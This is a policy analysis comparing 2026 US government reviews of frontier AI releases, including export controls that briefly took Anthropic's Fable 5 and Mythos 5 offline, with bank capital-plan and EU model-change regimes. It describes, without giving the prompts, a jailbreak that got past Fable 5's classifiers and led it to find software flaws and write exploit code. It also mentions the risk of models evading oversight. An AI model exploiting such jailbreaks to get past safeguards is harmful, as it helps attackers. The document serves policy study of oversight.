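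The text in the Federal Register describes a voluntary procedure. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure.

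The 30 days therefore run up to a limited release, and a public launch could come much later. The order does not provide for a decision at the end of the period, so it sets no criteria for one. Taken alone, it is closest to the bank rules that only require a firm to notify its regulator, but it is less demanding because a developer can decline to take part.

The section on frontier models ends by saying that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

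The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that agencies had until 1 August to define a covered frontier model. The framework was due at the same time. For two months, the order encouraged developers to submit models before the procedure for doing so was finished.

### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are small AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours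 trying to get past these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

It is unclear whether the government had agreed to the launch. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic gave several notices of the planned release and the government did not object. Anthropic has also said it received explicit approval. A bank in this position could have produced its notice of non-objection, but Anthropic cited no such document in its statements of 12 and 30 June.

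Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of the first Glasswing partners, then found a narrower jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

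Officials said they spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. A letter followed at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, quotes the wording. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military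 intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn.

Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter, because the department privately informs a company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. This letter was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

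Lutnick's order left American users unrestricted but covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

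The letter's legal basis is open to doubt. Export control specialists told Reuters that developers generally do not export AI models. Their customers use the models remotely, and the export regulations do not control remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Herrera and Nolan also note a possible free-speech objection, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied with the letter within hours, so no court had to decide these questions.

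### Two reasons for one order

The government gave Anthropic two reasons for its order, and they do not fit together well. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, while officials cited the jailbreak in conversation. But any criminal, American or foreign, could use a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to separate its foreign users from American ones, it could have obeyed the order and still left the jailbreak open to every American customer.

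The company and the administration also disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Officials maintained that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous capabilities.

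Anthropic had an interest in the result of this comparison, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it. One outsider who read the report, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter urging the government to lift the restrictions. The government did not publish a technical assessment in reply, so Anthropic's account is better supported.

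### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June. The talks stalled two days later but resumed, and on 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations on a list attached to the letter. The list had more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

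Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could require a licence again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters).

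Bank of America's conditional non-objection in 2015 is a close parallel, but the bank's conditions ended once the Federal Reserve accepted its new plan. Anthropic's promises extend to future models, and the government can reopen the case whenever it decides circumstances have changed.

Anthropic also went beyond the letter's requirements by promising government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power. It has a commercial reason to avoid another shutdown. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be harder if investors thought the government might switch off its products (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

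Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, and a weaker model then handles them. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, one part of the department thought highly of the old safeguards even though another part had blocked the model because of their weakness.

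### Competing accounts of the motive

Administration officials blame Anthropic's attitude for the export controls. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

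A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the problem. The two sides also disagree about whether its executives were hard to reach that Friday, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June executive order, though the order asks only for voluntary cooperation.

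Others suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its product was. A White House official told Axios that the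 Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the order.

Retaliation alone does not explain the timing well. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Two weeks after the order, the government also held back an OpenAI model, though it had no comparable feud with that company. But the government made a request to OpenAI, whereas it gave Anthropic a 90-minute ultimatum and then an order, and bad relations may explain the difference. The government could have addressed the suspicion of retaliation by publishing its reasons.

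### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June. It described the model and its plans to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both the company's announcement and the Axios report.

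This wait was much shorter than the nine weeks banks waited in 2015, but banks knew their decision date months ahead. OpenAI could say only that it was working with the government to reach general release as fast as possible. Axios reported that the company considered such reviews unsustainable.

The order of 2 June did not cover what happened to GPT-5.6. It describes government access before a model goes to trusted partners, but not holding back a public launch once the partners have the model. The threshold was also unclear. An administration official had said on about 13 June that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration. GPT-5.6 may have reached that level, or the government may have lowered the bar. Outsiders had no published standard to check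 against.

### The unpublished framework and the White House Accord

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). The next day officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Only participating companies can see the details.

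The White House's AI vetting plan would reportedly exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

There is some case for keeping the benchmark secret, and the executive order already classifies it. A published list of hacking tasks would help developers train their models to the test and might give attackers ideas. The case is much weaker for keeping the procedure secret, including who decides, how long a review takes, and what happens when a developer disagrees. The Federal Reserve kept much of its stress test models from the banks and still published the rule that governed its decisions.

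Secrecy also favours the companies that have seen the framework. Others must guess whether their next model falls under it, and a new company may not know what large competitors have agreed to do. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may still share a model with foreign governments.

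The White House Accord of 29 September provides for internal controls, internal checks, outside auditors and board oversight at AI developers. The Federal Reserve examined similar arrangements when it reviewed banks' capital planning, but it could also object to a plan if they were weak. Such arrangements can make a developer's evidence more reliable, but they can't decide for the government whether a model may be released.

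### Whether this is licensing

Nobody disputes that the government has influenced releases, but people disagree about whether this amounts to a licensing system, which the executive order expressly disclaims.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The administration now sets the standards for the most powerful models, influences who receives them early, and decides when the public can have them, all without explicit authority from Congress. Conner worries that a president could abuse this power, for example by secretly letting one political party use a new model before an election and not the other. A person familiar with the June events told Axios that the export control letter had created "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer risk defying the White House.

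The administration says that developers take part voluntarily and that it does not approve releases. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", as quoted by IAPP. Officials present the action against Anthropic as an exception and blame the company for it. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that the department had worked diligently and resolved its concerns in just two weeks.

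The administration has a reasonable answer on the narrow legal point to Conner, who sees a stark contradiction between the order's disclaimer and the export controls. The disclaimer limits only what the section on frontier models authorises, and the order leaves other powers alone. Lutnick acted under a different law, so the two documents can both be valid, provided that export law reaches models that people use over the internet.

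The critics have the stronger case in practice. AI developers, like the banks Tarullo describes, have good reason to follow official advice that does not legally bind them. OpenAI could have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but two weeks earlier it had seen the government shut down its competitor's best model in an afternoon. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note, but this is an inference, since OpenAI was already discussing its releases with the government and might have agreed anyway. Still, it is hard to call a request fully voluntary when the official making it has just shut down a competitor's model.

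The threat is limited because a developer that verified its users' nationality could keep serving Americans. Americans lost access to Fable 5 under a licence requirement for foreign users only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A developer that could do so would still lose its customers abroad and could not let its foreign engineers work on the model, so few developers would want to risk such a requirement.

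The sharpest disagreement is over procedure. Anthropic, the target of the government's shutdown, wrote in its 12 June statement that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and allow developers to go to court.

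### What the reviews share with a non-objection regime

The 2026 reviews already restrict the firm as a non-objection regime does, but they lack most of such a regime's limits on the regulator.

| | Capital plans, 2011–2019 | AI releases, June–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Nine to twelve weeks in most years, with a known date | 12 days for GPT-5.6 after its limited launch; 18 days offline for Fable 5; no date given in advance |
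| Conditions | Usually specific faults to fix by a deadline | Anthropic's promises, which include future models |
| Clearance | A notice of non-objection | Lutnick's letters to Anthropic; a reported "green light" for OpenAI |
| Published criteria | Minimum ratios and grounds for objection | None: a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
| Legal basis | A binding rule written for the purpose | A voluntary order, backed by export law written for other purposes |
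| Reasons | In writing to the bank, with a short public summary | A general risk in a private letter, and a jailbreak described by telephone |

The Federal Reserve's practice was sometimes messier than the banking column suggests, as with Citigroup and State Street. But outsiders could compare how it treated State Street and Zions because it had published both banks' ratios, whereas nobody can compare the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in the same way.

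While Fable 5 was still offline, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick for the missing information. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains 12 questions. They asked for the factual basis of the decision, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and whether it had shown Anthropic its evidence and let the company respond. They also asked what Anthropic had to do to have the restriction lifted and who would decide. For banks, the 2011 rule set out the grounds on which the Federal Reserve could reject a capital plan, who made the decision, and how a bank could seek reconsideration.

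## Deciding which releases and changes need sign-off

Under the capital plan rule, banks had to seek non-objection once a year, and again if they wanted to pay out more than the plan provided for. AI developers, by contrast, retrain models already on sale, connect them to new tools, and loosen or tighten safeguards whenever they see a reason to. Anyone designing a review of releases has to decide which of these changes need sign-off first.

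If the sign-off requirement is broad, reviewers get more cases than they can study, and serious cases wait behind trivial ones. But developers benefit under a narrow requirement from describing a large change as a small one, or from splitting it into parts that each fall below the threshold. European bank regulators have faced both problems since 2014 over changes to banks' internal models.

### Three classes of model change

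A bank with permission to use internal models estimates how likely its borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did. These estimates determine the risk weights of its loans and therefore the capital it must hold, so the bank can lower its requirement by revising a model. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts model revisions into three classes.

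| Class | What the bank must do | Fall in risk-weighted assets that puts a change in this class |
|---|---|---|
| Material change | Get the supervisor's permission first | 1.5 per cent or more for the whole banking group, or 15 per cent or more for the portfolio the model covers |
| Change needing prior notice | Tell the supervisor at least two months ahead | 5 per cent or more for the portfolio |
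| Any other change | Tell the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year | Anything smaller |

The percentages refer to risk-weighted assets for credit risk and for dilution risk, the risk that an amount owed to the bank shrinks, for instance because a customer returns goods. The bank itself compares the figures with and without the change, for the same loans on the same date, so growth in the portfolio cannot hide the effect. Only decreases count toward the thresholds, presumably because a bank trying to save capital would not make a change that raises its requirement.

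Supervisors also want the model to be right, and a model can get worse without lowering the total. The regulation therefore lists kinds of change that need permission regardless of their numerical effect. They include a new approach to assigning borrowers to risk grades, any change in the definition of default, a new basic method for estimating losses, and use of the model for loans in another business unit. A bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the strictest class.

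The European Banking Authority, which drafts these rules, has concluded that the list is too wide. The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) acknowledges that supervisors had been setting their priorities around banks' requests, which left them less capacity to investigate risks they had noticed themselves. Meanwhile, banks waited, sometimes for years, to use improvements to their models. The EBA proposed a revision in March 2026, which needs the European Commission's endorsement before it can replace the 2014 text.

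The revision keeps all the thresholds in the table and shortens the list. A bank would still need permission, for example, to replace a simple linear model with a neural network, or to rely on outside credit ratings instead of learning from its own borrowers' defaults. Adding a risk factor or correcting poor data would usually need only prior notice.

Banks had asked the EBA to go further and make quantitative thresholds the main trigger for permission. The EBA reviewed three years of changes and estimated that relying on thresholds alone would have removed about 70 per cent of the material ones, which had needed permission because of the kind of change they were, not their measured effect. The EBA thought such a cut unwarranted. A change in how a model ranks borrowers may have an effect only at another stage of the business cycle, when today's calculation is out of date. Lower thresholds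 would not have solved this, because they would mostly have caught changes that did not merit a closer look.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. A benchmark measures a model on a set of tasks at one time, and a new training method may alter the model's behaviour in situations the benchmark does not include. If only a jump in scores triggered a review, reviewers would miss such changes, so the rules also need to list the kinds of change that trigger one.

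A weakness of the EBA's shorter list, however, is that each bank decides which changes in how a model ranks borrowers are "fundamental" and so need permission. The bank chooses both the measure and the threshold, and a higher threshold means fewer changes to submit. Some banks asked for a common threshold for a similar test, on changes to the definition of default, but the EBA refused because models and portfolios vary too much.

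### How splitting an update could avoid the threshold

Suppose a banking group has €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, €10 billion of which come from business loans covered by one model. The group wants to revise its estimates of what it recovers from collateral when a borrower defaults. The revision would affect four kinds of collateral (offices, warehouses, vehicles and machinery) and lower the portfolio's risk-weighted assets to €8.2 billion. Assume the revision is not a type of change that always needs permission.

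The fall is only 0.9 per cent of the group's total but 18 per cent of the portfolio's, so the bank must apply. It has good reason to want a quick answer, because the revision would reduce the capital it needs by €144 million at a minimum total capital ratio of 8 per cent. If it could revise the estimates in stages and count each stage separately, it would not have to apply.

| How the bank makes the revision | Risk-weighted assets, € billion | Largest single fall | Class, if each step counts separately |
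|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10 → 8.2 | 18 per cent | Permission |
| Two kinds of collateral at a time | 10 → 9.1 → 8.2 | 9.9 per cent | Two months' notice |
| One kind at a time | 10 → 9.52 → 9.06 → 8.62 → 8.2 | 4.8 per cent | Notice afterwards |

The 2014 regulation forbids this: a material change "shall not be split into several changes or extensions of lower materiality". It does not define when several revisions amount to one change, but the EBA's draft does. Revisions to the same model count as one if the bank makes them at the same time, and so do revisions of the same nature, even if they come one after another. The EBA gives a similar example, in which a bank applies a new method for recoveries to some types of collateral first and to others later. Our bank would have to add up its four steps, which total 18 per cent, and ask for permission.

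The draft also makes an exception for changes that take more than a year to carry out. The bank may assess the stages separately if this makes the work more effective and efficient and the bank notifies the supervisor of its plan. A bank that spread its four steps of 4.8 per cent over more than a year could therefore take them without permission, although the supervisor would know about the plan and could intervene at any time.

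A change that affects several models counts separately for each. If one revision lowered a group's risk-weighted assets by 1.4 per cent through its mortgage model and 1.4 per cent through its business loan model, the total would fall by 2.8 per cent, but neither reduction would reach the 1.5 per cent threshold. The reduction in either portfolio might still reach that portfolio's own threshold of 15 per cent. The EBA chose this method mainly because it is simpler for banks.

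### Triggers that depend on the size of the firm

A regulator can avoid arguments about what counts as one change by basing the sign-off requirement on the firm. The Federal Reserve's yearly review, for example, applied to holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Such a threshold is easy to check and hard to avoid, since splitting up a bank is harder than splitting a model update into smaller ones. Size is also a fair measure of how much damage a bank's failure would do, though it is a poor measure of how well the bank manages its risks.

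The 2017 exemption from rejection over planning shows the difference. To qualify, a bank needed less than $250 billion in total assets and less than $75 billion in nonbank assets, and could not be one that regulators class as globally important. Twenty of that year's 34 banks qualified. According to the Federal Reserve, these banks still had to pass the quantitative test, and supervisors kept examining their planning as part of their ordinary work.

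Four of the exempt banks had earlier failed on planning. Ally, BB&T and Citizens had since passed, so there was a case for trusting them, but Santander still had not passed. The Federal Reserve could have exempted only banks that had recently passed, which would have kept Santander under review without burdening the other three.

Size is an even weaker guide for AI than for banking. A small bank's size limits how much money it can lose, but a small developer with enough borrowed computing power could train and publish a dangerous model.

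### What the state laws and the EU AI Act require before release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set one threshold for models and another for developers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California counts any later training by the same developer towards this total, so splitting the training into stages does not keep a model below the threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. New York first classified developers as large by computing power, then switched to revenue to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

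Under both laws, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. According to the California Legislature, large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

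Neither law makes a developer wait for anyone to read the report. In banking terms, these are requirements to give notice, in this case to the public. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out many of the stricter duties in an earlier bill, SB 1047, including annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. A similar law in Illinois does require audits.

Neither state sets percentages for "substantially modified" or provides anything like the European list of material changes. California's law also doesn't define a "material modification" of a developer's framework, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. This vagueness does little harm while developers only have to publish, because a developer in doubt can simply publish. If developers needed permission for a substantial modification, waiting could cost them weeks of sales, and their lawyers would read the term as narrowly as they could.

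The threshold of 10²⁶ operations will also become outdated as developers learn to get more from the same computing power. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Legislators replaced this power with a yearly report recommending changes, according to the California State Assembly. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed which companies the law should cover among the choices California had to make.

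The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's 2025 code of practice. Signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, but they can launch without waiting for a reply.

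The code comes closer than the state laws to the banking rules on model changes. A developer must update its report if a change materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. If the change is deliberate, the developer must update the report before putting the changed model on the market. The code's examples of such changes include further training, access to more tools and more computing power at the time of use. The developer itself still judges whether a change is large enough to require an update, much as a European bank decides which changes are fundamental.

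### The capability test and the exemption for open weights

Executive Order 14409 selects models using a classified benchmark of hacking skill, rather than computing power or revenue. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and other agencies develop the benchmark (Pillsbury, 2026). It measures a dangerous capability more directly than a count of arithmetic operations does, and it can catch a capable model that took little computing power to train. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it were bad at hacking. Developers also depend on the government to tell them whether a model is covered, whereas a bank can work out for itself whether it meets the 15 per cent threshold.

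Dahlkamp and colleagues report, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the framework the White House completed in August would exempt open-weight models. They add that open models did not yet match the best American ones. If that is the reason for the exemption, it is unnecessary, because the benchmark already excludes models below its capability threshold. The exemption would matter only once an open model passed that threshold, and review would then be especially valuable because nobody can recall the weights after release.

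A better argument for exempting open models from review is that a voluntary American framework would not cover China's many open-model developers, so American developers of open models would face a delay that their Chinese competitors did not. This is a good reason to review open models quickly, but it does not make them safer. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, excuses open models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk.

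### Seven hard cases

Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC until February 2025, warned in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) against assuming that AI is "close enough" to what bank supervisors already know. He recalls that before 2008, regulators and investors treated everything rated AAA as equally safe, although the label covered both ordinary corporate debt and complicated mortgage securities. Each banking trigger for sign-off therefore needs to be checked separately to see whether it suits AI.

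Developers often replace the model behind a service with a newer checkpoint, which is a version of the model's weights saved after further training. The banking rule for routine updates fits this practice fairly well. A bank that re-estimates a model with the latest year's data tells its supervisor afterwards, unless the result crosses a threshold. The percentages used as thresholds in banking do not carry over, because hacking skill is not measurable as a share of a portfolio. Splitting a large change into smaller ones is also a greater danger here, because ten small improvements may add up to a new capability without anyone intending to evade the rule. Reviewers should therefore compare each checkpoint with the last version they examined, rather than with the one it replaces.

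Adding tools can let a model that could only answer questions browse the web, run programs or spend money, without any change to its weights. Hsu gives the example of an AI agent that researches shares and then enters its own trades on a brokerage site, and argues that banks' existing rules for models, software and suppliers are not fit for it. A sign-off rule triggered only by changes to the model itself would miss this case. The European rule on extensions covers a similar case in banking, where a bank uses an unchanged model on new kinds of loans. Under the EBA's draft, the bank needs permission unless it can prove that the data behind the model are representative of the new loans. Even then, it needs permission if the new loans would add 15 per cent or more to the risk-weighted assets the model covers. A developer could likewise add a new tool without sign-off if it showed that the earlier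 tests had included tools of that kind.

A capability threshold does not detect a weakened safeguard, because the model is no more capable than before. The closest banking precedent is the EBA's treatment of validation, the checks a bank runs on its own models. A bank that drops one of these tests or lowers a pass mark must give two months' notice, while one that makes its checks stricter can report the change later. Whether a change weakens or strengthens an AI safeguard matters in the same way, but notice is too light a requirement because attackers can exploit a weaker safeguard on the day it changes. Many changes also do not clearly do one or the other. Banks told the EBA that replacing a test with a better one usually makes some results stricter and others more lenient. Similarly, a retrained classifier might block more hacking requests but miss more harmful requests of another kind.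 The EBA requires prior notice only when a change is unequivocally more lenient. For AI safeguards, it would be safer to follow the older rule that a firm in doubt must choose the strictest class.

Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to produce an answer. With more of it, a model can reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best, and so solve problems it couldn't before. California's and New York's thresholds count only the computing power used in training, and a firm's revenue doesn't measure inference compute either. A test based on results fits better, like the test for a fall in risk-weighted assets, which applies whatever caused the fall. But customers often choose how much inference compute to buy, so there may be no single moment of change to report. Reviewers could clear a model for use up to a stated amount of inference compute and treat any use above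 that as an extension.

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on the customers' own data. Requiring sign-off for every customer's version would overwhelm any reviewer, and a size threshold would miss most customers. New York's law does not treat companies that only build on other developers' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If a model is involved in an incident after an outsider has modified it, the original developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its report, according to the governor's memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). European Commission guidelines generally make the customer responsible as a provider only if the modification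 takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Under the 2014 regulation, a bank needs permission to apply its model to loans that an outside company decided to make, unless it can prove that its data suit those loans. The bank remains responsible for using its model on cases that someone else selected. A developer could similarly seek sign-off once for its whole fine-tuning service, by showing what happens to the safeguards when testers fine-tune the model as a malicious user would.

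A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, for instance to write code or help train its successor. A trigger modelled on capital plans would not cover this use, because nothing has left the firm. The rules on banks' internal models are more helpful, since they apply to models that a bank uses itself and never sells. They even require two months' notice if a bank starts using risk estimates in its own business that differ from those it uses for its capital requirement. According to DLA Piper, SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It would be reasonable to also require notice before a developer first uses a much more capable model internally. Requiring permission for each use would be unreasonable, because developers try out new checkpoints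 constantly and reviewers would have to follow every experiment.

A sign-off rule that looks for changes in a model would not cover publishing the weights of one already on sale, because the model is the same. But the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are published, and classifiers that run on the developer's own computers don't come with the download, so notice afterwards would be pointless. The trigger for capital plans fits this case because it applied to money leaving the bank. A bank had to include its dividend in the plan every year, even if the amount had not changed.

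## Assembling the evidence and finding people able to judge it

When a release needs sign-off, the developer has to produce evidence, and someone outside the company has to be able to judge it. Large banks learned to assemble a detailed file every year, and the Federal Reserve employed examiners who knew the banks well enough to question what they submitted. AI developers already produce some comparable evidence. Examiners are harder to find because many of the people with the right skills work for the developers.

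### What a bank handed over

The capital plan was the main part of the file. In its instructions for the 2020 round, the Federal Reserve (2020) told banks to project their revenues, losses, reserves and capital for each of the next nine quarters. They had to do this under four scenarios, two from the Federal Reserve and two of their own. A bank subject to all five capital ratios in the instructions could therefore have to project 180 ratio values (5 ratios × 9 quarters × 4 scenarios), each built up from forecasts for separate businesses and types of loan.

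The bank also filed data reports known as the FR Y-14. Monthly reports described individual mortgages and credit card accounts, quarterly reports covered assets such as business loans and securities, and a further set contained the bank's projections. The Federal Reserve based its own projections on this data.

If the standard forms missed a material risk, such as an exposure that arises and disappears within a day, the Federal Reserve expected the bank to report the risk, explain why the forms missed it and estimate its possible effect. A designer of AI reviews could copy this duty directly. A developer's own staff will often be the first to notice a dangerous ability that the standard tests do not cover, and the developer should have to report it.

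A bank had to document the data and assumptions behind its models. It also needed evidence that someone had checked whether each method suited its purpose, and that internal auditors had independently reviewed the whole process.

The board of directors, or one of its committees, had to approve the plan before the bank submitted it. According to the Federal Reserve, managers at banks with deficient plans had commonly failed to make sure that the analysis was reliable or to tell the board about its weaknesses. Supervisors expected the board to review the plan properly, which it could not do if it had seen only the favourable results. The same check would work at an AI developer, where an examiner could ask whether the people who approved a release had read the worst test results.

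Bringing a failing bank's systems up to standard could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as the reporting on Deutsche Bank and Santander indicated. The Federal Reserve reduced the paperwork by sampling. In 2018, for example, it asked for evidence of model checks for only two kinds of consumer lending, credit cards and car loans. For the 2020 round, it told each bank by letter in December, about four months before plans were due, which areas it would examine, and the bank had to send documents only for those areas.

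Banks also wrote to a secure mailbox with questions about what the rules required, and the Federal Reserve told them when to expect a reply. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended in 2016 that it give banks such time frames. The Federal Reserve published the questions and answers so that every bank had the same information. An AI developer that has not seen the White House's unpublished framework has no such help.

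### Examiners inside the bank and examiners who compare banks

An examiner who knows only one bank cannot easily tell whether a weak forecast is unusual or typical of the industry. The Federal Reserve therefore divided the work between teams dedicated to a single bank and teams that compared many banks. The dedicated teams assessed governance, risk management, controls and scenarios, because judging these requires long familiarity with the bank. Comparison teams assessed the forecasts of losses and revenues, which they could benchmark against other banks' methods. Another comparison team worked alongside the dedicated teams to keep their judgements consistent.

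The dedicated team also drafted the recommendation on whether to object, but only after a national committee had reviewed its ratings. The people who knew the bank best therefore had a lot of influence over the final decision but did not make it. Throughout the year, examiners also compared a single practice, such as internal audit, across several banks. The Federal Reserve chose these practices each autumn and used the findings in its next review.

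Examiners at the largest banks have long spent much of their time on site, where they read internal reports, meet managers and can follow a problem from month to month. A reviewer who sees only a finished submission has to rely on what the bank chose to include, and has little time to find out what is missing.

Most of what these examiners learn is confidential by law. The information belongs to the supervisor, and a bank generally may not disclose it without permission, even to answer public criticism. Confidentiality encourages managers to be frank, since what they admit to an examiner will not be published. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether a supervisor's decision, such as the one on Citigroup in 2014, was sensible.

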